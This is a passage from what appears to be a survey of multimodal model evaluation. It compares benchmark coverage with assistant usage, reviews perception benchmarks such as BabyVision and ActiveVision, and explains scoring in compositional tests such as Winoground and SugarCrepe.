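The usage data come from just after Copilot began accepting images, while the list of benchmarks runs to May 2026. Demand also depends on what models can do. Someone who gets a working program from a mockup in 2026 will probably make more such requests than someone who got poor code in 2024. Requests for code and long documents may therefore be more common now than these figures suggest.

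The labels are also imperfect. Two people labeled the same 200 session summaries, and their agreement had an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 means identical sets of labels. GPT-4o mini scored 0.76 against one person and 0.77 against the other. Any two of the three labelers shared at least one label in about 96% of sessions, but a session is assigned to the right pair only if both labels are right. Using summaries adds some error, since human labels based on summaries had an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels based on full conversations.

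The benchmarks were harder to label. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different sets of capabilities for 500 of 864 tasks, and a third model settled the disagreements. Benchmark tasks could also have up to four capabilities, which gives six pairs, while sessions could have at most two, which gives one. This difference tends to raise the ratios, so the surplus of recognition with reasoning is probably smaller than a ratio of 3.12 implies, and the shortage of knowledge with writing may be even larger than a ratio of 0.22 implies.

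The categories were drawn from user sessions, but they also depend partly on an earlier benchmark. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini six starting categories adapted from MM-Vet, a top-down benchmark that tests abilities in combination. The model kept all six and added code, data analysis, document processing and image editing. Repeated runs produced similar lists, but this is weak evidence that the categories came from the data if each run started from the same six. This method could easily miss a need that does not fit MM-Vet's division of abilities, such as admitting that a photograph is too blurred to read.

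The comparison also depends on which benchmarks Li, Lu and colleagues noticed and included in the online list that accompanies their survey, because Ye and colleagues took their 253 papers from that list. The examples Ye and colleagues give for code with recognition omit two existing tests of writing code from images. Fu and colleagues describe ChartMimic, which has 1,000 examples of turning a chart into Python code, and Ye and colleagues themselves cite Design2Code, a test of building web pages. The comparison also excludes text-only benchmarks of writing and programming, although these probably cover part of what users need when the image is just a screenshot of text.

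Finally, the ratio counts every task once, so a task with 50 questions that nobody uses counts as much as one with 5,000 questions that every developer reports. The ratio therefore measures what researchers have built, and counting the benchmarks in developers' release reports might give a quite different result.

These problems make the exact ratios unreliable, so they should not be used to set quotas. The shortage of tests for long writing and code from images is probably real, however. More than 50 tasks would have to be mislabeled to close the gap for knowledge with writing. Fu and colleagues also named creative writing and commercial tasks as gaps two years earlier, without any usage data.

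### Why test what users rarely ask for

How often people use an assistant for a task is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would cause. Li, Lu and colleagues stress robustness and safety in sectors where errors are dangerous, but such uses can be a tiny share of conversations. The Copilot sample excludes business accounts, so it would miss most hospitals and factories even if they used the assistant every day.

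A test sampled from real usage can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a dangerous type of request appears in one in 1,000 sessions, and an evaluator draws 500 sessions at random. The chance that none of them contains such a request is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Even if one appears, a single case is very little evidence of how often the model fails on such requests. An expert who knows about the danger can instead write 100 test cases for it.

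Giving each ability the same quota of questions, regardless of how often people use it, also helps with diagnosis, because developers can then detect a moderate change in a rarely used ability. Spatial awareness, for example, appears in either 481 or 139 of the Copilot sessions (about 1.1% or 0.3%), depending on which of the two counts is right. If MMBench allotted its 3,217 questions in proportion to use, about 36 or 10 would test spatial awareness. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the score) would be about 8 or 16 percentage points. With the 125 questions that MMBench guarantees each ability, it is about 4.5 points.

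Li, Lu and colleagues point out that models that were good at grasping an image as a whole showed weak understanding of spatial relations on SEED-Bench. Spatial understanding matters to anyone who reads X-rays or maps, even if Copilot users seldom need it. Ye and colleagues partly accept this point, since they want to add tests of complete jobs to the existing tests of perception and reasoning.

User conversations can still reveal dangers that an expert's list omits, so evaluators looking for rare failures should search them for complaints and strange requests as well as counting the common requests.

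### Categories taken from user conversations

Two earlier projects built tests from conversations on public websites where visitors could ask two unnamed models a question about an image and vote for the better reply. *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 20,000 conversations and 8,000 votes. GPT-4V sorted the voted-on conversations by question type and image subject. The most common question types were recognition, description and analysis, and the most common subject was entertainment, mostly games, films and television.

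Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) gathered 230,000 conversations for *VisionArena* between February and September 2024. They used software to group 50,000 English conversations by topic, inspected the groups, and defined eight overlapping categories: captioning, reading text, coding, identifying things or people, homework, humor, diagrams and creative writing. The main surveys have no separate categories for homework and humor. Most of the eight categories, like others based on applications, are more useful for choosing a model than for finding out why it fails.

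A model's rank depends on the task category. InternVL2-26B, for example, ranked ninth of 17 models overall, but seventh for captioning and eleventh for homework. Part of its success with captions came from the style of its answers.

These projects also show that benchmarks have no single pattern of use to copy. On the VisionArena site, visitors who chose one model to talk to asked more about code, homework and diagrams, while those who compared two unnamed models asked more for captions, jokes and stories. Chou and colleagues suspect that the first group wanted free help with daily work. Medical questions, maps and help for people with impaired vision were rare, and the users probably worked mostly in science and technology.

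The labeling rule also affects these counts. Chou and colleagues found that most questions on their site required reading text, whereas reading was recorded in 17% of sessions in the higher of the two Copilot counts. The studies had different users and different labeling rules. Chou and colleagues counted every question that needed any reading, while Ye and colleagues recorded at most two capabilities per session, so reading was often left out in favor of more prominent ones.

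Both projects chose the 500 prompts in their final tests for diversity rather than in proportion to use. Chou and colleagues drew theirs evenly across topic groups, so a rare topic received about as many prompts as a popular one. Each test closely reproduces the model ranking from its own project's website, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for Chou and colleagues and 0.94 for Lu and colleagues, where 1 means an identical order. MM-Vet matched Lu and colleagues' website ranking second best, after their own test. A top-down benchmark can therefore predict which models visitors prefer, at least when the models differ greatly in quality, even if its mix of questions differs from what visitors ask.

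More recent benchmarks combine queries from different sources. *MiroEval* (2026) tests systems that research a question and write a report, so it covers some of the long-form writing that Ye and colleagues found missing. Of its 100 queries, 65 are based on patterns from an internal trial with users, and the other 35 were generated from current web trends. Only 30 queries, all from the user-based group, include images or other non-text material.

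An evaluator can also keep equal quotas and apply usage weights afterwards. Suppose model A scores 90% on recognition with reasoning and 40% on knowledge with writing, while model B scores 75% and 70%. Weighted by the number of benchmark tasks (218 and 16), A leads 87% to 75%. Weighted by Copilot sessions (3,437 and 3,563), B leads 72% to 65%. This requires no new questions, and an organization can replace the Copilot figures with counts from its own records. The organization should keep the results for rare but dangerous failures out of the average and set a separate minimum score for each.

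## Measuring perceptual understanding

Perception tests check whether a model can identify what an image shows, such as its objects, positions, counts and text. By late 2026, the best multimodal models read ordinary text about as accurately as people and located common objects better than specialized software. But they often miscounted large numbers of similar shapes, and the models of mid-2026 could rarely trace one line through a tangle of others. This uneven performance comes partly from the tasks themselves and partly from differences in resolution, tools and scoring.

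### What the tests ask

Most perception tests cover some or all of seven abilities. For each ability, a model can sometimes guess the answer from general knowledge, and a good test item prevents this.

| Ability | Example question | How a model might answer without looking closely |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Which animal is this? | Guess from the setting |
| Fine discrimination | Do these two outlines differ? | Answer "no", which is usually safe |
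| Counting | How many legs does this cat have? | Give the usual number |
| Localization | Where is the mug? | Name a likely place, such as the table |
| Depth | Which car is nearer? | Choose the larger one |
| Tracking | Which socket does this cable reach? | Choose the closest socket |
| Reading text | Which word is on the sign? | Give the likeliest word and miss a spelling mistake |

Tests of localization and depth often need to measure how close an answer is to the correct one. When a model draws a box around an object, testers usually calculate intersection over union, which is the area the model's box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. If each box covers 100 pixels and they share 60, they cover 140 in total and the score is 60/140, or 0.43. This is below the common threshold of 0.5, even though more than half of each box overlaps the other. For depth,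 a common measure is relative error, which is the error divided by the true distance. A model that places an object at 3 metres when it is 2 metres away has a relative error of 0.5.

### Items that require looking

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) accepted a question only if it met five conditions. The wording had to be clear, for instance about whether partly hidden objects count. There had to be a single correct answer, and the image alone had to support it. Three people working independently all had to answer correctly. Finally, nobody should be able to work out the answer from the text alone. Ambiguity or a lack of expert knowledge therefore can't explain a model's failure on such a question.

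Su and colleagues then removed questions that had become too easy for current models. This keeps the test useful for comparing models, but it also means they probably misread ordinary images less often than their scores suggest.

To build the *BabyVision* benchmark, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example pictures, searched the web for similar ones, and discarded any that contained much text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable picture, and two experts had to agree on both the answer and the reasoning. They ended up with 388 questions from about 4,000 candidate images.

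*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of images that are hard to put into words. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairwise relations, too many for a short description, so a model has to keep going back to the image. To make each image, a program first draws random shapes, dots and curves, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator then redraws the result as a realistic photograph, turning tangled curves into ropes on driftwood, for instance. The redrawing could change a count or break a line, but people matched the original answers 96% of the time, so it rarely did.

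### BabyVision and the tests before it

Two benchmarks from 2024 showed that models with expert knowledge could fail at simple visual tasks. On MMVP, models confused images that had obvious visual differences. BLINK turned classic computer vision problems into questions that people can answer almost at a glance, and people scored 95.7% on it, well above the models of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that MMVP is now too easy to distinguish between the leading models.

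BabyVision, published in January 2026, has 22 types of task in four groups: fine discrimination, visual tracking, spatial perception and visual patterns. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the full test. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, the benchmark of college-level questions, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its low BabyVision score.

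Results differed greatly across subclasses. On one line-following task, Gemini scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, while most other models scored zero. No model scored above 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, some of which are hidden from view, though adults answered every question correctly.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini did better than the average three-year-old but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. On a 20-question test, that gap is only about four questions, and all the children came from one school.

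Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KidVis*, found a similar gap on ten tasks of 50 multiple-choice questions each. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.3%, while the best model, GPT-5, averaged 67.3%. GPT-5 scored lowest on tracking, at 48.0%. When a picture showed a five-legged cat, models often answered that it had four legs.

KidVis reports scores for six abilities, but each task counts toward two of them. Tracing a path, for instance, counts toward both tracking and concentration. A model that fails only at path tracing will therefore look weak at both, so the task scores are more informative than the ability scores.

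### What later models score on BabyVision

Developers have reported much higher BabyVision scores since January, mostly for models that could run Python code. With Python, a model can enlarge part of an image, separate its colors or measure a shape. When the Chinese developer Kimi (2026) released its K3 model in July, its results table included the following scores.

| Model | BabyVision with Python | PerceptionBench |
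|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 59.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 47.2% |

Claude Fable 5 was less than four points behind the adults. It is hard to say how much of this progress comes from better vision, because the table has no BabyVision scores without Python. Kimi reported scores with and without Python for the earlier K2.6 model, and Python raised the score from 39.8% to 68.5%. Alibaba Cloud lists two figures for its Qwen3.5 model, 52.3% and 43.3%. Anyone who quotes a BabyVision score should therefore say whether the model had tools.

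Training on similar puzzles may also have helped. Chen and colleagues built 1,400 training examples in the same way as the test, and other developers could easily do the same.

The same five models score lower on PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test of elementary perception. Its questions target known weaknesses, so the low scores are partly due to how Kimi chose the questions. Still, they show that a model can score 90% on BabyVision with Python without having mastered perception.

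### GPT-6 Astra across computer vision

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 34 capabilities, using all or part of 55 benchmarks. They compared the results with published scores for people and for specialized vision models. GPT-6 Astra was usually the strongest of the six.

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
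|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | People: 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | People: 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | People: 95.8 |
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | Specialized model: 78.4 |
| Fine discrimination | 86.1 | People: 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | People: 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | People: 98.9 |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | Specialized model: 91.0 |
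| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | Specialized model: 0.44 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | People: 82.0 |

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general models do best on tasks that depend on meaning or whole objects, and worst on those that require exact measurement, faithful reconstruction or expert visual knowledge. In pathology images, models could often find a cell nucleus but not name its type. When asked to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, GPT-6 Astra, working with an image generator, added a fifth pin to the four in the original.

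The strength of a claim that a model has reached "specialist level" depends on how strong the reference model is. On finding a described object in a 3D scene, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8, compared with 46.5 for the reference model. But that reference was Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older general model, and people scored 95.0.

### HumanSightBench and ActiveVision

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models on Su and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark, with 65.6%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max with 63.9%. Astra did well on fine discrimination (83.4%) but got only 27.5% on counting, which was still the highest counting score of any model. In an earlier round of testing, 61.8% of the counting questions were never answered correctly by any of the eight models. Reading and the recognition of shapes and charts make up 71% of the benchmark, so the overall score is a poor measure of counting or tracking.

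These figures can also overstate how accurate a model is for a user who asks only once. Su and colleagues report pass@3, which counts a question as solved if at least one of three attempts is right. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% therefore means that its average accuracy on a single attempt was between about 22% (if it got each solved question right only once in three attempts) and 65.6% (if it got them right every time).

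ActiveVision, from July 2026, produced much lower scores. It has 17 tasks in three families: scanning an image for many scattered items, following a connected path, and comparing details in different places. Zhang and colleagues tested models on five items per task, 85 in total. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got three right. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item.

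With so few items, GPT-5.5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain, although there is clearly a gap between models and people.

Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold. In counting tasks, models reported too few items, and the share they missed grew with the true number. In path tasks, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. When asked which parts of two panels differed, they missed 73% to 100% of the real differences but rarely reported false ones, so they seem to have defaulted to "same".

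Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which came out later. It solved 84% of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, compared with 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that it is better at tracking than its predecessors. Every line-tracing score is a multiple of 4%, so there were probably only about 25 questions. Even so, the difference is large enough that it would be unwise to apply ActiveVision's 10.6% to the newest models.

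### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Best model | Score | People | Tools | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | 94.1% | None | Average of three runs |
| BabyVision, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 94.1% | Python | Average of three runs |
| HumanSightBench | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | Three people solved every item | None reported | Right at least once in three attempts |
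| ActiveVision | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% | None | Exact match |
| ActiveVision with coding agents | Claude Fable 5 | 50.6% | 96.1% | Code and image tools | Exact match |

Many questions in broad benchmark suites need only one or two facts from an image. A model can record that a sign reads "Exit" or that a chart peaks in May, then answer from those facts. A tangle of ropes can't be summarized this way, because following one rope takes a series of steps that each depend on the last, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

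Tests with the same label can also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on counting and 98.1 on reading text in Rasheed and colleagues' study, but 27.5% and 58.0% on HumanSightBench. The benchmark includes an image with 106 rings of one color among many others, and a speech bubble with the misspelled word "cirto", which four leading models read as "grito". Su and colleagues also removed the easy questions from HumanSightBench, so the two counting scores measure different parts of the same ability.

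**Resolution.** Thin lines and small marks can disappear if a system shrinks an image before the model receives it. *ResVision* (2026) describes a method that changes how images are resized and inspects selected regions more closely. Its BabyVision results, averaged over four models and three runs, show which tasks benefit.

| Group | Questions | Image given directly | With ResVision |
|---|---|---|---|
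| Visual patterns | 51 | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| Fine discrimination | 163 | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| Spatial perception | 91 | 39.7% | 68.1% |
| Visual tracking | 83 | 40.0% | 50.7% |

Accuracy, weighted by the number of questions, rises from about 44% to 72%. Fine discrimination gains 36 points, so many of those errors probably came from lost detail or from not looking closely enough. Tracking gains only 11 points, so a clearer view isn't enough to follow a line. HumanSightBench can't establish the cause of the errors, because Su and colleagues resized the images for some models and not for others, while people could zoom in.

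GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on BabyVision with Python and 10.6% on ActiveVision without tools, a gap of 73 points. When Zhang and colleagues let the model write and run code on ActiveVision, it scored 37.6%. Tools therefore account for roughly 27 of the 73 points, and the rest must come from differences in tasks, scoring and setup.

Code worked best for comparing shapes, where an agent could crop a template and measure it. It helped little with following paths. Of 25 path-following items, GPT-5.5 solved one, Claude Opus 4.8 three and Claude Fable 5 ten. The agents also took 12 to 15 minutes per item, about 25 times as long as a person.

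One failure shows why writing code can't replace accurate perception. An agent had to count the enclosed regions in a network of lines on cobblestones. For a connected network, the number of regions is the number of lines minus the number of junctions plus one. The image had 77 lines and 68 junctions, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent's code counted some of the texture as part of the network, found 67 lines and 56 junctions, and returned 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. The formula was right, but the agent did not notice that its marked-up image was wrong.

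ActiveVision gives no credit for a count of nine when the answer is ten, or for a path with one wrong label. This lowers the counting scores in particular. Strict scoring doesn't explain the failures on paths, though, because the models went wrong almost at once instead of getting most of the steps right.

The broad benchmark suites give buyers a reasonable guide to how well a model reads documents or finds objects. A model that must trace wiring diagrams or count cells needs to be tested on images of that kind, with the same resolution and tools it will have in use.

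### Telling a perception error from a reasoning error

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model misread the image or drew the wrong conclusion from what it read. Evaluators can find out by asking about individual facts in the image, by replacing the image with a correct description, or by having someone label wrong answers by cause.

Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, combined the first two methods in MathLens, a set of 926 geometry problems. Each problem has a set of facts S, such as "angle ABC is 50°", and an operation φ, such as "find angle A". The correct answer is f(φ, S), the result of applying the operation to the facts. Because a program draws the diagram from S, the tester knows every fact that the model needs to see. The model then takes three tests:

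- **The full problem:** the diagram and the question.
- **Perception probes:** a separate question about each fact in the diagram, about seven per problem.
- **The text version:** the same question with all the facts written out and no diagram.

A wrong answer to a probe indicates a perception error, and a wrong answer to the text version indicates a reasoning error. If a model passes all the probes and the text version but still fails the full problem, Chung and colleagues assign the error to a remainder category, which they interpret as a failure to combine perception and reasoning.

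They used the method mainly to compare training strategies in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Training on written reasoning examples mostly improved performance on the text version. Reinforcement learning with images after that training mostly improved perception. As both improved, the remainder made up a growing share of the errors.

The share of errors not attributed to perception or reasoning alone can grow even if models haven't got worse at combining the two. Suppose a model makes 40 perception errors, 40 reasoning errors and 20 other errors. If training cuts perception and reasoning errors to 10 each, the share of other errors rises from 20% to 50%, although there are still 20 of them. Evaluators should therefore report counts as well as shares.

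The method has other limits. Chung and colleagues' example probe has two options, so a model that sees nothing would pass it half the time by guessing, though it would pass seven in a row only once in 128 attempts. The remainder can also include perceptual problems that the probes miss, such as failing to find the right part of a crowded diagram. Outside geometry, somebody has to decide what goes into the description, and if they mention only the relevant car in a street scene, they have already done part of the reasoning.

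Labelling failures by cause works for any kind of image, but it relies more on judgment. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* on a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, with questions about things that a scene implies but doesn't show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People scored 93.1% on its 522 tasks, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

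Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers into eleven causes. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things not shown (such as motives or earlier events), and only 5% to faulty logic. The two most common causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). When at least five models failed the same task, a median of 80% of their failures had the same cause.

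Logic accounts for a small share partly because Guo and colleagues excluded tasks that required calculation or specialized knowledge. They also define perception broadly. It includes judging size and fit, and errors in those judgments caused 62% of the failures on questions about what is physically possible. Li, Lu and colleagues class spatial relations as reasoning, so they would get a different split between perception and reasoning. The result is good evidence that models miss visible clues in everyday scenes, but it doesn't show that perception causes half of all multimodal errors.

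Labels also depend on what can be inferred from an answer. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts to count the 106 rings in a HumanSightBench item. The reasoning that Su and colleagues examined contained coordinates for the rings, which looked like careful measurement but led to totals that changed from run to run. A reader could reasonably label this as poor perception, poor counting or invented evidence. Su and colleagues warn that a wrong answer may also come from a misunderstood question, an unexpected answer format or a mistake by the judge.

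### One item, step by step

One BabyVision picture shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to a colored bin. The question is which bin each object goes into. The correct answer is blue for the cup, yellow for the newspaper and green for the apple core. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got the newspaper right but swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

In its written reasoning, the model described following the cup's line around the outside to the green bin and the apple core's line to the blue one, then gave the newspaper the remaining bin. Its correct answer for the newspaper is therefore not evidence that it traced that line. The other two answers are reversed, as they would be if the model had switched between the two lines where they cross. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation, but the model's account of its reasoning may not match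 how it reached the answer, so a tester should check.

The tester can start by repeating the question several times, because a random guess at matching three objects with three bins is right one time in six. Replacing the objects with the letters A, B and C also prevents the model from using recycling rules to answer.

The tester next asks probe questions. Some should ask for the colors of the bins and the positions of the objects. Others should show an enlarged crossing and ask where the line entering from the left comes out. The tester then replaces the picture with a written list of connections, such as "the cup's line runs to point 1, point 1 leads to point 4, and point 4 leads to the blue bin". The list should not state directly which object goes into which bin, because that would give away the answer.

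| Crossing probes | Written connections | Full item | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Perception |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
| Wrong | Right | Right | A lucky guess or a shortcut |

Suppose the model names every bin correctly and solves the written version of the task, but follows the wrong line out of two of the crossings. The error is then perceptual, and extra training in logic is unlikely to fix it. The tester can confirm this by giving each line its own color. If the model then succeeds, it could already find the bins and match them to the objects, and its earlier errors came from confusing the lines.

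Small perceptual errors add up along a line. A model that chooses the right exit at each crossing 95% of the time will follow a line through ten crossings correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). It would pass nearly every probe and still often fail the full item, and this would look like a failure to combine perception and reasoning. To check, the tester can make versions with two, five and ten crossings. If accuracy per line falls from about 90% to 77% to 60%, accumulated perceptual errors are enough to explain the failures. If accuracy is already far below 90% with two crossings, the model probably has trouble following the line itself.

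## Measuring compositional reasoning

Compositional reasoning, as used so far, requires identifying how the parts of a scene are arranged. The captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" contain the same words. A model that only checks whether a picture shows plants and a lightbulb can't determine which caption fits, because the captions differ only in what surrounds what.

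In 2022, every model tested scored below chance on the strictest measure of compositional reasoning. By 2025, a model that generates text answered about 70% of the same items correctly. Models that only compare an image with a caption still score below chance, and some leading text-generating models still make many compositional errors in crowded scenes.

### Two meanings of "compositional"

Some researchers also use "compositional" for tasks that chain several steps or abilities, such as reading two prices from a menu, adding them and comparing the total with a budget. A model that matches each price with the right dish may still fail this task because of poor arithmetic, which is not a mistake about arrangement. It does make a mistake about arrangement if it uses a price that belongs to another dish, even if its arithmetic is correct.

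Winoground, ARO and the word-swap items in SugarCrepe test arrangement. MM-Vet, which combines abilities, and We-Math, which breaks problems into steps, test chaining. *MMCOMPOSITION* (2024) mixes the two, with questions about attributes, relations, object interactions, counting and complex compositions. GPT-4o did worse on it than the best open model, but you can't tell from an overall score whether a model confused arrangements or miscounted.

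Tests of compositional reasoning can also require other skills. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis of Winoground in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

### Winoground's text, image and group scores

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of 400 items created by four experts. Each item has two photographs, I0 and I1, and two captions, C0 and C1, which use the same words in a different order. C0 matches I0, and C1 matches I1. The model computes a similarity score s(C,I) for each of the four caption-image pairs, which measures how well the caption matches the image.

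Suppose a model gives these scores:

- s(C0,I0) = 0.90
- s(C1,I0) = 0.80
- s(C0,I1) = 0.70
- s(C1,I1) = 0.75

The table shows how this item fares under Winoground's three rules and under a matching rule that other researchers proposed in 2025.

| Rule | Condition for a point | Result in the example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text score | s(C0,I0) > s(C1,I0) and s(C1,I1) > s(C0,I1) | 0.90 > 0.80 and 0.75 > 0.70: pass | 1/4 |
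| Image score | s(C0,I0) > s(C0,I1) and s(C1,I1) > s(C1,I0) | 0.90 > 0.70, but 0.75 < 0.80: fail | 1/4 |
| Group score | All four inequalities hold | One does not: fail | 1/6 |
| Matching rule | s(C0,I0) + s(C1,I1) > s(C1,I0) + s(C0,I1) | 1.65 > 1.50: pass | 1/2 |

The model gives the right caption the higher score for each photograph. However, it scores I0 above I1 for both captions, so it picks the wrong photograph for C1.

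For a model that scores at random, the text score and the image score each have a chance level of 1/4, because each requires two independent comparisons to come out right, each with probability 1/2. The group score has a chance level of 1/6, or 16.7%, rather than 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, because the text and image scores use the same four numbers. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) derives this by counting the orders in which the four scores can fall. An item passes only if the two correct image-caption combinations have the two highest scores, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

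Every model Thrush and colleagues tested had a group score below this level. The best, VinVL, scored 14.5%. CLIP, which turns the image and the caption into separate lists of numbers and compares the lists, scored 30.75% on text, 10.5% on images and 8.0% on groups. People scored 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%.

A model can have a group score below chance because it consistently prefers one image, as well as because it favors the wrong arrangement. If it gives the brighter of two photographs a much higher score whatever the caption, it will choose that photograph for both captions and fail the image score, even if it always prefers the right caption for each photograph. This probably happened often in 2022. When both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background, most models had a group score of zero.

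The human figures are probably too low. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each image matched a caption, seeing one pair at a time, and the pair's score was the share who said it matched. The workers never saw the two captions or the two photographs side by side, which would have made small differences easier to notice.

### ARO's swapped words

Winoground is too small to show reliably which kinds of arrangement cause errors. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ARO, which has more than 50,000 test cases. In each case, the model must choose the correct caption for one image.

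In the relation test, the model chooses between the correct caption and one that swaps two objects, such as "the tree is behind the dog" instead of "the dog is behind the tree". In the attribute test, the wrong caption swaps two properties, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". Chance accuracy is 50% in both tests. In a third test, the model has to pick the original caption from a set that also contains four scrambled versions of it, so chance is 20%.

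BLIP got 88% of the attribute cases right and CLIP got 62%. On relations, most models scored near or below chance. Given a picture of a horse eating grass, BLIP assigned 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse".

Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that training leads vision-language models to treat a caption as a "bag of words", a list in which order doesn't matter. Models like CLIP learn to pick out an image's caption from a batch that also contains captions for other images. The captions in a batch usually mention different things, so a model can succeed without using word order. When the researchers shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval tests, most models did only slightly worse.

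However, ARO has a serious flaw, because some of its wrong captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", can be rejected without seeing the image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two text-only models on ARO and similar benchmarks. One rated captions for plausibility and the other for grammar, and each chose the caption it rated higher. Text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks. Some wrong captions hardly made sense, such as "Right has word another word. There is a words."

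This flaw casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. CLIP did poorly even though the wording gave the answer away, so its low score is still evidence of a weakness. But a high score could come from understanding the image or from spotting odd sentences.

Some apparent progress came from models spotting odd sentences. To improve CLIP, developers had trained it to reject captions with swapped words. This raised accuracy on swaps made by the older methods to 94.5%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. When Hsieh and colleagues tested the same models on more natural wrong captions, the training raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 76.2%, while people scored 99.5%.

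### SugarCrepe's repair and its limits

Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write fluent, sensible wrong captions for their own benchmark, SugarCrepe. The older method had changed "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" to "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches", while ChatGPT wrote "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches". People then removed any new caption that was still true of the image.

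In the third step, the researchers balanced the remaining clues. For each item, they calculated how much more plausible and grammatical the correct caption was than the wrong one. They kept equal numbers of items with opposite gaps. For example, if the correct caption scored higher by a certain amount in 300 items and lower by the same amount in 100, they kept 100 of each. The two text-only models then scored about 50%, which is chance.

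SugarCrepe has 7,512 items, but only 912 of them (12%) create the wrong caption by swapping parts of the correct one. The others replace an object, attribute or relation, or add something that isn't in the image, so a model can often solve them by checking whether the image contains what the caption mentions. The best CLIP models got 96.9% right when the wrong caption replaced an object. On swaps, the best scores were 67.5% for objects and 74.9% for attributes, while people scored 99% and 100%. The swap scores are therefore the ones to report when measuring how well models understand arrangement.

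Some clues survived the repair. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, audited 17 benchmarks and found two other ways to do well on SugarCrepe without images:

- **Length:** When the wrong caption adds a detail, it is usually longer. Language models tend to give longer texts a lower total probability, so LLaMA2-13B got 92.0% to 93.6% of these items right by choosing the more probable caption.
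- **Style:** People wrote the correct captions for COCO, a well-known photograph collection, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. A captioning model trained further on COCO averaged 82.4% without seeing any of the test images, compared with 72.9% for CLIP with the images. It also beat CLIP on both kinds of swap.

The balancing step removed only the clues that its two text models could detect. The grammar model used for filtering averaged 52.7% on SugarCrepe, but two closely related models reached 67.8% and 68.5%, and another language model reached 79.5%. Filtering with more models would probably still leave other clues.

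Udandarao and colleagues instead recommend group scoring, which requires no filtering. A model that ignores the images picks the same caption for both, so it can be right for only one of them and always fails the text score.

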